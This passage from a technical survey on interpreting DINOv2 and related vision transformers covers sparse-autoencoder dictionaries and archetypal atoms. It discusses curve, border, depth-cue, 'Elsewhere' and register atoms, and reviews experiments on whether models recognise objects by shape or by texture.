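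Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation for the stability. In the published implementation, each atom starts at one of the cluster centres, and every run uses the same centres. Two runs therefore have identical dictionaries before training begins. To separate the effect of this shared start from the effect of the constraint, they gave an ordinary SAE the same start. They report the distance between runs, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the paired atoms:

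| Training on DINOv2 activations | Distance between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The dictionaries agreed most closely when training runs shared a start and did not use the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on a language model from separate random starts. Their dictionaries moved closer together during training but ended about twice as far apart as those of ordinary SAEs.

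This is good evidence that much of the reported stability comes from the shared start. The DINOv2 experiment used only images of rabbits, and the test with separate starts used only the language model, so the constraint could still help on DINOv2 in other conditions.

Some evidence for the archetypal method does not depend on stability. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and trained dictionaries with exactly one atom per object. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single atom indicated whether the object was in a collage. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94.5% and the TopK SAE 81.4%. Always answering "absent" would score 56% with nine objects and 80% with twenty, so the TopK result is weaker than it looks. Starting from cluster centres may have helped the archetypal SAE here too.

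### How the 32,000-atom dictionary was built

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues applied the archetypal method to DINOv2-B, the 86-million-parameter model, in its version with four registers. They proceeded as follows:

1. They passed 1.4 million ImageNet images through the model. Each image gives 261 vectors of 768 numbers.
2. They used k-means to summarise these activations as 128,000 cluster centres.
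3. They defined 32,000 atoms, each a weighted average of the centres, so the dictionary has about 42 times as many atoms as dimensions.
4. They computed the coefficients with a one-layer encoder and BatchTopK, allowing eight active atoms per token, or 0.025% of the dictionary.
5. They trained the weights and the encoder for 50 passes through the data.

The result reconstructs the activations with an $R^2$ above 88%, where

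$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|a_t - \hat a_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|a_t - \bar a\|^2}$$

The sums run over all tokens $t$, and $\bar a$ is the average activation. Eight coefficients and the indices of their atoms thus replace 768 numbers, losing up to 12% of the variance.

### What the missing 12% may contain

Some of the remainder is probably due to the limit on how many atoms each code can use. If a patch has ten active features, a code with eight atoms has to leave out two or merge some of them. Other features may have no atom because they are rare in ImageNet. DINOv2 learned from a much broader collection, so it may have such features for satellite images or unusual textures.

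The remainder may also contain information that isn't sparse, such as some information about position. In the longer version of the paper, Fel and colleagues describe three atoms that are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Every patch has a position, so a method that looks for rarely active features is poorly suited to capturing it.

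The remainder could also reflect structure that a fixed list of directions describes badly. Fel and colleagues found that about ten archetypes, fitted separately to each image, could reconstruct that image's tokens as well as the SAE did. The archetypes have an advantage here, because the SAE has to use the same dictionary for every image. Still, the result suggests that the tokens of one image have a simpler structure than the dictionary captures, which is part of Fel and colleagues' argument for treating concepts as regions.

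A small share of the variance can matter a lot. If all 768 dimensions varied equally, a dictionary could ignore 92 of them and still reach an $R^2$ of 88%. The average can also hide poor results for particular tokens. The class and register tokens are only 5 of the 261, so large errors in them might barely change the average.

One way to check is to use a linear probe, such as one that estimates depth. With $e = a - \hat a$ for the remainder, the probe's output for an activation is

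$$V a = V\hat a + V e$$

where $V$ holds the probe's weights. Running the probe on $\hat a$ and $e$ separately would show whether the remainder contains information that the task needs.

### Composition, splitting and absorption

Sparsity can also lead an SAE to divide features wrongly. Researchers have studied this mostly in language models, so the visual examples here are made up.

*Composition* means that one atom stands for several features together. Suppose a model represents "red" and "round" by directions at right angles, and a patch of tomato has both at strength 1. Two separate atoms would have coefficients that sum to 2, while a single atom halfway between them would have a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and take up one of the eight places instead of two. If red, round things are common in the data, training may well favour the combined atom. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026)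 lists studies of whether SAEs learn composed features, and studies of features that SAEs fail to learn.

*Splitting* occurs when a feature with one atom in a small dictionary has two or more in a larger one, as when "fur" becomes "dog fur" and "cat fur". *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for it with features such as "this word begins with L", measuring how well a probe could identify the first letter from a limited number of atoms. Going from one atom to two improved the score considerably for L, which indicates that the feature had split, but made little difference for N. Sparser SAEs showed more splitting.

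In *absorption*, a general atom fails to activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific atom represents them instead. A dictionary might have one atom for birds and another for penguins. If the penguin atom already includes the bird direction, activating the bird atom as well would increase the sparsity penalty, so the bird atom stays at zero for penguins. The bird atom's gallery would not reveal this, since every patch in it would show a bird. Finding the gap requires checking labelled bird photographs for ones that do not activate the atom.

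*A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. The DINOv2 dictionary is wide and very sparse, so it may have the same problem. Matryoshka SAEs could reduce it, because a small inner dictionary with no room for a penguin atom has to represent penguins with its bird atom.

### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

In the two-dimensional example, (0.6, 0.8) could be a third feature that the model uses, or a combination of the first two features occurring together in that ratio. The activations are the same in both cases, so the reconstruction is equally good.

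A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without being informative. The 768 neurons reconstruct every activation exactly, and so does any rotation of them. A dictionary with one atom for every training activation would need only one active atom per token, but it would just list the data. Limiting both the number of active atoms and the size of the dictionary rules out these cases but still leaves many solutions. The TopK SAEs in the stability table reconstruct nearly 90% of the variance, but their atoms differ greatly between runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

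The atoms also depend on what the SAE decomposes. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compares SAEs trained on DINOv2 and DINOv3 activations with SAEs trained on other vectors computed from the same networks, which it calls centroids. The dictionaries learned from centroids transferred better to other tasks and were more active on new images. Reconstructing activations accurately may therefore not give the most useful description of the network.

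Agreement between runs that start from different points is better evidence than good reconstruction that a method has found the true atoms. In the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, such agreement correlated at 0.90 with how well a method recovered the true atoms. But each atom in their synthetic data was active independently of the others. In photographs, features such as fur and ears regularly appear together, so separate runs could agree on one atom that combines them even if the model represents them separately.

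## The detectors found: edges, curves, textures, borders and depth cues

Researchers find out what an atom responds to by looking at the patches that activate it, drawing test images, or altering photographs and measuring the activation again. Good reconstruction alone does not show this. The evidence for the detectors below is uneven. Some curve detectors have passed several independent tests, while many DINOv2 atoms have a name only because researchers looked at a gallery of images and agreed on one.

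### The precedent in InceptionV1

The best-tested visual features come from InceptionV1, the convolutional network used in most of the experiments on synthesised images. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied a family of neurons in one of its earlier layers. Each neuron responds to curved outlines in a particular orientation.

The researchers tested in several ways whether these neurons detect curves. The synthesised images for the neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that excite them. The researchers also drew curves at many angles and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle. This plot, called a *radial tuning curve*, peaks at a particular angle for each neuron, and the peaks of the whole family cover the full circle. Finally, they examined the weights. A detector for the upper half of a circle should take input from detectors for rising lines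 on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right, and the weights have this arrangement.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in the same network that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. A sharply focused dog in front of a blurred lawn produces this transition along its outline, even where they are the same colour. The researchers again studied the neurons using photographs, artificial patterns and weights. The weights connect each neuron to detectors of fine detail on one side and of smooth areas on the other.

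The artificial images rule out explanations that a gallery cannot. If a neuron responded to plates and wheels as objects, a plain drawn arc should barely activate it.

### Curves and positions in a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* looked for similar features in transformers. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on each layer's output in three models of similar size: a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, a CLIP model, and DINOv2 with registers. They labelled 200 features per layer by hand, grouped similar ones into categories and checked each other's labels.

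They also compared SAE features with single neurons. For each layer, they rated 640 displays as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not (0), without knowing whether each display showed a feature or a neuron. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found features clearer than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features seemed to respond to the space between two objects or to vanishing points. Viewers who gave a high rating saw a pattern, but they may have misidentified it.

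In the label-trained ViT, early features mostly responded to colours and lines, and later ones to parts and objects. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, for example, the most important features up to layer 5 responded to green. A feature for round shapes appeared in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8, and one for Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

The second layer of this ViT contains curve detectors. The researchers repeated the radial tuning test and found that each detector was active at a specific angle, and that together they spanned the range of angles. The test provides much better evidence than a gallery because it measures how activation changes with angle.

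The researchers then traced which earlier features contribute to a later one. For an earlier feature $u$, a feature $d$ in the next layer and a target $m$, they estimated the importance of the connection as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a line feature is 3 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.6 to a curve feature, and each unit of the curve feature adds 0.5 to the target. The connection then has an importance of 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9.

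For a layer-3 feature that responds to the upper half of a curve, the main connections ran from colour contrasts in layer 0 to lines in layer 1 and a simpler curve in layer 2. Researchers had already found the same order in InceptionV1, which has a very different architecture. Because the method averages each feature over all patches, it can show that line features contribute to a curve feature, but not that the lines lie along an arc and so form a curve. The weights of InceptionV1 do show that arrangement.

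The label-trained ViT also has *position detectors*, features whose activation depends on where a patch is in the image. In early layers they respond to particular rows, columns or single patches, and in deeper layers to broader, more diffuse areas. Together, the position detectors cover the whole image. One layer-3 feature is active on the left side of objects. Its inputs include a broad position feature from layer 1, which draws on two narrower ones from layer 0. Another input is the part of the layer-2 activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, so this account of how the model finds an object's left side is incomplete.

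### How features form during training

The survey examined fully trained models. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features as they developed. They trained a very small ViT on ImageNet labels for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. Its 12 layers represent each token with 192 numbers. They trained SAEs on the class token at many combinations of layer and epoch.

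To find a feature again at another layer or epoch, they correlated how strongly it responded to each image in the two places. They first applied the original SAE to the new activations, then looked for the best match in an SAE trained on those activations, and kept the higher of the two correlations. They say a feature *migrates* if the layers where it is easiest to detect shift by more than one on average.

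Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers. Where it was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Migration towards deeper layers never involved more than about 4% of the features at any layer and epoch. Features may move towards earlier layers because deep layers detect a property first and earlier layers later become able to compute it. Features in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers.

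More features became specific to one ImageNet class as training went on. Järve and colleagues counted a feature as class-specific if one class clearly dominated the images that activated it. They found 70 such features out of 825 (8%) after the first epoch and 461 out of 1,406 (33%) after the last. Training with labels directly rewards such features, so the same increase may not occur in DINOv2.

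The tracking method is also quite permissive, because it ignores only similarities below half of each feature's best match elsewhere. A feature whose best match has a correlation of only 0.2 can therefore still be traced through the layers by correlations just above 0.1. Because the study covers only class tokens, it provides little evidence about edge or texture detectors in patch tokens. Järve and colleagues note that self-supervised training remains untested.

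### Scoring an atom's importance for a task

The most detailed inventory of DINOv2's features is the 32,000-atom dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. To choose which atoms to examine, Fel and colleagues measured how much each one contributes to the output of linear probes for three tasks: classifying the photograph, labelling its regions and estimating depth.

Let $w_j$ be the probe's weights for output $j$, such as the category "rabbit". If the dictionary rebuilds an activation as $\sum_i z_i d_i$, with atoms $d_i$ and coefficients $z_i$, the average output is

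$$\mathbb{E}[y_j] \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

Each term in the sum is one atom's importance for that output: its average coefficient multiplied by its alignment with the probe. A made-up example shows how the two factors combine:

| Atom | Average coefficient | Alignment with "rabbit" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on rabbits' ears | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Active on most of the background | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
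| Active on paving stones | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The ear atom has ten times the alignment of the background atom but ranks lower because it is active on few patches. The score therefore favours atoms that are active over large areas.

For a linear probe, removing an atom lowers the average output by exactly the atom's importance score. Several established attribution methods give the same ranking in this case, which is why Fel and colleagues treat the score as the standard choice. But a high score doesn't always mean that an atom affects accuracy, because an atom that raises the output for every category equally would score high without changing which category the probe picks. The score also describes a probe trained after DINOv2, so it shows what information DINOv2 makes available, not what DINOv2 itself uses.

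The three tasks used mostly different atoms. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary, probably because its probe has to separate a thousand categories. The 100 most important atoms for each task were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms were. This similarity is partly a result of how the atoms were selected. For example, if two unit-length atoms both have a dot product of 0.8 with the same unit-length probe direction, their dot product with each other must be at least 0.28.

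### Border atoms

The 50 atoms most important for labelling regions on ADE20K were all active along object contours or other boundaries. Different atoms followed animals' ears and limbs, the edges of towers, rooflines and the spines of sea urchins, but they all marked a narrow strip along the edge of the object. The atoms also point in similar directions.

Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 devotes part of its representation to object boundaries. All 50 atoms follow boundaries, so coincidence is unlikely. But the label "border" comes from looking at maps of where the atoms are active. Unlike the curve detectors, these atoms have not been tested with drawn edges, so it is unclear which kinds of boundary they respond to. If an atom followed the outline of a shirt but ignored the stripes printed on it, that would suggest it responds to object boundaries, whereas an atom that also followed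 the stripes would be closer to an ordinary edge detector.

Border atoms also rank surprisingly high, given that most patches a region probe has to label lie inside a region rather than on its edge. The 50 atoms are only 0.16% of the dictionary, and their rank does not show that the probe could label interiors with them alone. Removing them and measuring accuracy separately for interiors and edges would show what they contribute.

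### Three families of depth cue

A single photograph offers several clues to depth. Parallel rails seem to converge in the distance, shadows reveal the form of a surface, and a camera focused on a nearby object blurs what lies behind it. To see which clues DINOv2's atoms respond to, Fel and colleagues took the atoms most important for a depth probe trained on indoor scenes from the NYU dataset. They then altered photographs in five ways and measured how each atom's activation changed:

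- a local median blur, meant to suppress shadows
- a blur over the whole image, which removes fine detail
- a high-pass filter, which emphasises geometric patterns
- soft edge enhancement, which keeps contours
- a geometric warp, which distorts perspective

Each atom thus had a profile of five responses. They plotted the profiles with UMAP, a program that places similar items near each other on a flat map, and saw three clusters:

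| Family | Manipulations with the clearest effect | What the atoms seem to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Warping and high-pass filtering | Converging lines and vanishing points |
| Shadow | Median blur | Soft lighting gradients and cast shadows |
| Local frequency | Whole-image blur and median blur | Changes between detailed and smooth areas |

This is better evidence than a gallery, because the researchers changed the photographs and measured the result. The evidence is most convincing for the perspective family, since warping a photograph changes the directions of its lines but keeps most local detail.

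The shadow family is less certain. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A filter seven pixels wide erases a shadow three pixels wide, but it also erases a dark hair one pixel wide, and it leaves the middle of a shadow twenty pixels wide unchanged. An atom that loses activation under this filter may therefore respond to thin dark details. The local-frequency atoms are also sensitive to the median filter, so the shadow atoms differ from them mainly by responding less to the whole-image blur. The name "shadow" still depends on what the researchers saw in the pictures. A better test would add a shadow to a rendered scene without changing anything else.

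The families also overlap. In a blog post about the work, Fel and colleagues report that most depth atoms respond to a mix of cues, and only some respond selectively to one kind. When they plotted the 500 most important depth atoms by direction instead of by response, they saw two groups rather than three. The three families are probably best understood as kinds of cue that these atoms combine in different proportions.

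The local-frequency atoms resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, and Fel and colleagues cite the work on those detectors. The evidence for this resemblance would be stronger if someone ran the same artificial patterns through DINOv2 and found atoms that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other.

### "Elsewhere" atoms

Some of the atoms most important for classification are active almost everywhere except on the object. In photographs of a rabbit, for instance, such an atom may be active on the grass and sky but not on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts and show examples for rabbits, foxes and cats, in each of which one is among the three most important atoms for the category.

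From a gallery, anyone would take this atom for a background detector. But its activation disappears when the object is removed from the picture. To find out which part of a photograph causes the activation, the researchers used a masking test called RISE. They hid random parts of the photograph, ran the result through the model and recorded the atom's activation $f$, 8,000 times per explanation. Pixel $i$ then gets the score

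$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot m)\ |\ m_i = 1\right]$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $m$ is a random mask and $m_i = 1$ means that the mask leaves pixel $i$ visible. The score is the atom's average activation over all the runs in which that pixel could be seen.

Suppose that the atom has an activation of 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and that each mask shows or hides the whole rabbit with equal probability. A pixel on the rabbit scores 1, because the rabbit is visible in every run that counts towards that pixel's score. A pixel on the grass scores 0.5, because the rabbit is visible in only half of the runs that count towards its score. The map is therefore brightest on the rabbit, even though the atom is active on the grass. In the real maps, the animal was also the most important region.

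The test is good evidence that the object causes the activation. Fel and colleagues go further and interpret the atom as the logical statement that the object is in the picture but not in this patch. They also mention a simpler possibility, that evidence for the object's category is spread over the background. This would help the classifier, which uses the average of the patch tokens along with the class token, so evidence in any patch counts equally.

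If the simpler possibility is right, the atom should also be active on the object itself, and the dictionary method could be the reason it isn't. Only about eight atoms can be active on each patch. On a patch of rabbit, these may be atoms for fur, ears and outlines, and one of them may already include the direction that means "there is a rabbit in this picture". The Elsewhere atom would then get a coefficient of zero although the information is still there, which is called absorption. Taking the dot product of the Elsewhere atom with the tokens on the rabbit would help to test this. If it is as high there as on the grass, the "not in this patch" part comes from the autoencoder, not from DINOv2.

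Either way, these atoms show that an atom can be active in one part of an image because of what is in another part. Activation heatmaps show only where the atom is active.

### Register-only and position atoms

To find atoms tied to a particular kind of token, Fel and colleagues averaged each atom's activation at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. They call the result the atom's *footprint*. Scaled so that its values $p_t$ add up to 1, a footprint has the entropy

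$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

An atom equally active at all positions has an entropy of log 261, about 5.6. An atom equally active on the four registers and inactive elsewhere has an entropy of log 4, about 1.4, and one active on only a single token has an entropy of 0.

Most atoms had high entropy. Only one atom was active exclusively on the class token, and it was active in every image, so it probably marks the token's type rather than the picture's content. But hundreds of atoms were active only on registers. Their galleries suggest they respond to properties of the whole photograph, including motion blur, lighting, rippling reflections, wide-angle distortion, shallow focus and artistic style.

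The footprints are measurements, but the descriptions of the register-only atoms come from inspection alone. These descriptions would be easy to test, for example by adding motion blur to a sharp photograph and checking whether the motion-blur atom becomes active.

These descriptions also seem to conflict with earlier results, but they could both be true of the same model. A probe could identify aircraft models from a single register, and Varma and colleagues thought that register features in the small DINOv2 concerned objects. An atom for aeroplanes would normally be active on the patches that show an aeroplane, so it would not count as register-only even if it were active on registers too. Selecting atoms that are never active on patches therefore leaves mostly those for properties that no single patch shows.

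Other atoms have footprints confined to one part of the image, such as the left edge or the bottom. They include the three always-active position atoms, whose activation is weak. Fel and colleagues suggest that some of the localised footprints may also reflect where things usually appear in the training photographs. An atom for blue sky, for example, would be active mostly near the top. Shifting a photograph sideways would separate the two explanations, since the activation of a true position atom should stay in place while the content moves.

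### Texture, shape or neither

Judged by whether the property would survive shuffling the tiles of a photograph, the detectors fall into the following groups:

| Detector | Where found | Evidence for the label | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | InceptionV1 | Drawn curves, photographs, weights | Local outline |
| Curves | Label-trained ViT, layer 2 | Activation at different angles | Local outline |
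| High-low frequency | InceptionV1 | Artificial patterns, photographs, weights | Texture change |
| Local frequency | DINOv2-B | Altered photographs, inspection | Texture change |
| Borders | DINOv2-B | Inspection | Edges or object outlines |
| Perspective | DINOv2-B | Altered photographs, inspection | Layout of the scene |
| Shadow | DINOv2-B | Altered photographs, inspection | Neither |
| Elsewhere | DINOv2-B | Masking test | Neither |
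| Register-only | DINOv2-B | Footprint, with meaning by inspection | Neither |
| Position | DINOv2-B, label-trained ViT | Footprint or average activation map | Neither |

The two frequency detectors are the clearest texture detectors here, though they respond to a change of texture rather than to a material such as fur or gravel. DINOv2 may well have atoms for particular materials. None of the three tasks was designed to reveal them, so their absence from this list is weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks them.

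Curve detectors respond to pieces of outline too short to count as configural shape. Perspective atoms depend on how a scene is arranged across the picture, not on how an object's parts are arranged. The border atoms could be the best candidates for shape because they follow whole silhouettes, but a set of local edge detectors, each responding to its own short piece of outline, could produce the same map.

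Shuffling an image's tiles would help here too, because an atom that responds to local edges should stay active on the pieces of outline inside each tile, while one that depends on the whole object should weaken. The test would have to ignore patches next to the cuts, because cutting creates new edges. A positive result for one atom would not show whether the model as a whole recognises objects by their shape.

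### Whether self-supervision produces them

Curve detectors are not unique to self-supervised models. They also occur in InceptionV1 and a ViT, both trained with labels. Similarly, the curve atoms in Thasarathan and colleagues' shared dictionary occur in DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained ViT, and differ only in how strongly each model responds to large curves. Curves are common in photographs and useful for many purposes, so very different kinds of training may produce curve detectors.

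Position atoms are different because the designers gave the network each patch's position as an input. Training determines how long the network keeps this information. Fel and colleagues could read a patch's exact position from the activations up to layer 8 of DINOv2-B, but accuracy fell sharply after that.

The dictionary study covers only DINOv2-B, and nobody has applied the same procedure to a ViT of that size trained with labels or captions, so its border, depth, Elsewhere and register-only atoms can't be compared directly with features in such a model. Attention maps outline objects less well in label-trained models than in self-supervised ones, so border atoms might be weaker or rarer in label-trained models. Elsewhere atoms may have a counterpart in the last layer of label-trained ViTs, although the shopping-cart unit that Ghiasi and colleagues found there was active on the cart as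 well as around it.

The depth atoms may come partly from the training photographs that Oquab and colleagues selected for their resemblance to depth-estimation datasets. These photographs had no depth measurements, but they may contain more corridors, streets and furnished rooms than a random sample of the web. Training the same model on unselected images would show whether the depth atoms still appear.

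The register-only atoms are the most surprising result, because DINOv2 was trained with random blurring and colour shifts, which should discourage the class token from representing blur or lighting. The registers have no loss of their own, so they may store the information about the photograph's condition that the class token is trained not to represent. If so, a label-trained ViT with registers but without these distortions should have fewer such atoms, or should have them on the class token too.

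## Experiments on whether the model recognises by texture or by shape

A model can contain curve and border detectors and still recognise objects by their texture. For example, it might identify an elephant by its wrinkled grey skin and use outlines only to separate the animal from the grass. To test whether a model relies on texture or shape, researchers change one or the other in a picture and record which category the model predicts. DINOv2 doesn't output categories by itself, so they add a classifier trained on labelled photographs.

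### A cat with an elephant's skin

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2019, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one category with the texture of a different one. A typical *cue-conflict* image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. "Cat" counts as a shape answer, "elephant" counts as a texture answer, and the score ignores all other answers:

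$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of shape and texture answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test has 16 categories and 1,280 images, made from 160 shape pictures and only 48 texture pictures.

People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture in 70–80% of trials. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) summarise these figures in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Training on photographs with altered textures raised the networks' shape bias. For years afterwards, many researchers considered it established that CNNs rely mainly on texture. But the early results concern CNNs trained with labels, so they provide little evidence about DINOv2.

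### Why the ratio is hard to interpret

The main objection is that shape bias measures shape only relative to texture. In this made-up example, a network gets worse at recognising textures and no better at recognising shapes:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 600 | 480 | 25% |
| After | 200 | 200 | 880 | 50% |

Its shape bias doubles. The ratio also doesn't measure how good a network is overall. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

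Doshi and colleagues use a corrected version, which multiplies the ratio by the share of all trials with a shape answer and takes the square root of the product. This separates the 8% model (0.25) from the 80% model (0.80). But it only partly solves the problem, because it still rises from 0.20 to 0.28 in the example above.

The effect also appeared in real networks. Removing the conflicting texture from the background and keeping it only inside the object's outline raised shape bias substantially across 86 models. The gain was about as large as the gain from training on altered textures, although the models had not changed.

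One problem with cue-conflict images is that people agree poorly about which texture they contain. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues measured agreement of 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The test is also limited to a preselected set of categories. Across a group of ImageNet-trained networks, this restriction raised average shape accuracy from 4% to 20% and average texture accuracy from 21% to 30%. Shape accuracy as a share of the two combined rose from 16% to 40%, so the scoring method can affect the result as much as a change of network.

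### Suppressing one cue at a time

Another method is to remove a cue and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, list three flaws in the 2019 experiment. The "texture" also included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence over the whole picture. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

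Burgert and colleagues showed 800 photographs from 16 categories to 20 people and a range of networks. The people saw each image, unchanged or altered, for 200 milliseconds. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles. To suppress texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that preserves strong edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the unchanged ones.

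| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT trained with labels | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this reliance.

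The comparison between the two cues is not quite fair. By the researchers' measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while the smoothing left about half of the texture. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore reflect how much of each cue they removed. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with very high confidence.

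Local shape also differs from configural shape, which is the arrangement of an object's parts. A 3-by-3 shuffle destroys that arrangement, yet the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, so it seldom needed the arrangement. People kept 96.5%, though they can certainly recognise an object by the arrangement of its parts. Suppressing a cue therefore shows whether an observer can do without it on easy photographs. Testing whether the observer can use the cue requires making the other cues useless. This experiment did not include any DINO models.

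### Contrastive and masked-image training

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. *Masked-image modelling* trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a picture. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared a contrastive method, MoCo v3, with a masked-image method, SimMIM. Both models were ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet, so differences in architecture or data cannot explain the results.

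They first measured *attention distance*, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. If $a_{qk}$ is the attention weight from patch $q$ to patch $k$, and $d(q,k)$ is the distance between them in the picture, then for $N$ patches

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \sum_k a_{qk}\, d(q,k)$$

In the later layers, this distance was much larger in the contrastive model, but all its patches attended to nearly the same places, usually along the outline of the main object. A patch on a dog's ear and a patch of grass had almost identical attention maps. In the masked-image model, attention stayed local and depended on the patch. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar difference mathematically, in which contrastive learning collapses to global attention patterns and masked reconstruction produces diverse ones.

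Park and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on both models and tested them on pictures with altered textures. The contrastive model relied more on shape than a label-trained ViT did, and the masked-image model relied more on texture. Fine-grained noise also harmed the masked-image model more than the contrastive one. The researchers conclude that contrastive learning favours shape and masked-image modelling favours texture.

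This is good evidence that the contrastive model depends less on fine surface detail, but weaker evidence about configural shape, because pictures with altered textures still contain local pieces of outline. Park and colleagues also treat low spatial frequencies as shape and high ones as texture, which is only roughly true, since a sharp outline contains high frequencies and a texture of broad stripes contains low ones.

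DINOv2 doesn't fit neatly into either group. The attention of the original DINO resembled that of the contrastive models, but DINOv2 adds a masked-patch loss. The closest comparison is a hybrid that Park and colleagues trained with

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the combined model used fine detail in its early layers and broad structure in its later ones, and it classified ImageNet better than either method alone. DINOv2 may show the same pattern, but SimMIM reconstructs pixels and DINOv2 doesn't, a difference that could matter a lot. In Weng and colleagues' larger models, the DINOv2-style masked loss made surface appearance harder to read from the last layer, the opposite of what we would expect from a bias towards texture.

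### Later tests of DINOv2 and DINOv3

Kim and colleagues tested DINOv2 on a replacement for the cue-conflict images. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, then made pictures that isolate the relevant cue. A model gets 1 point for ranking the correct category first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. All three DINOv2 models significantly preferred shape, both on the new pictures and on the original cue-conflict images. Since the new shape and texture pictures show different categories, some of the preference on them could come from clocks being easier to classify than corals. The significance tests show that the preference differs from 50%, but they don't show that it is large.

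*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 ViTs, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe on photographs to tell whether a patch belongs to the main object or the background. They then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours and retested the probe. Most models' probes still worked well, and several lost no accuracy. The probes also worked on artificial shapes that resembled no familiar object. They tended to choose surrounded or convex regions, but not symmetrical ones.

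Masked-image models did best overall in this study. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Separating an object from its background is done patch by patch, and the information for it usually peaked in the middle layers. A model could use shape to find an object and still use texture to classify it.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3's features carried over best to new viewpoints, followed by those of DINOv2 and DINO. The paper suggests that these features support shape cues better, but stable texture features could also help. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that the largest DINOv2 beat the CLIP and MAE models tested on three-dimensional shape, but was only half as accurate as people. A model can therefore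 favour shape over texture and still represent an object's full form poorly.

### Sixteen tiles that make two animals

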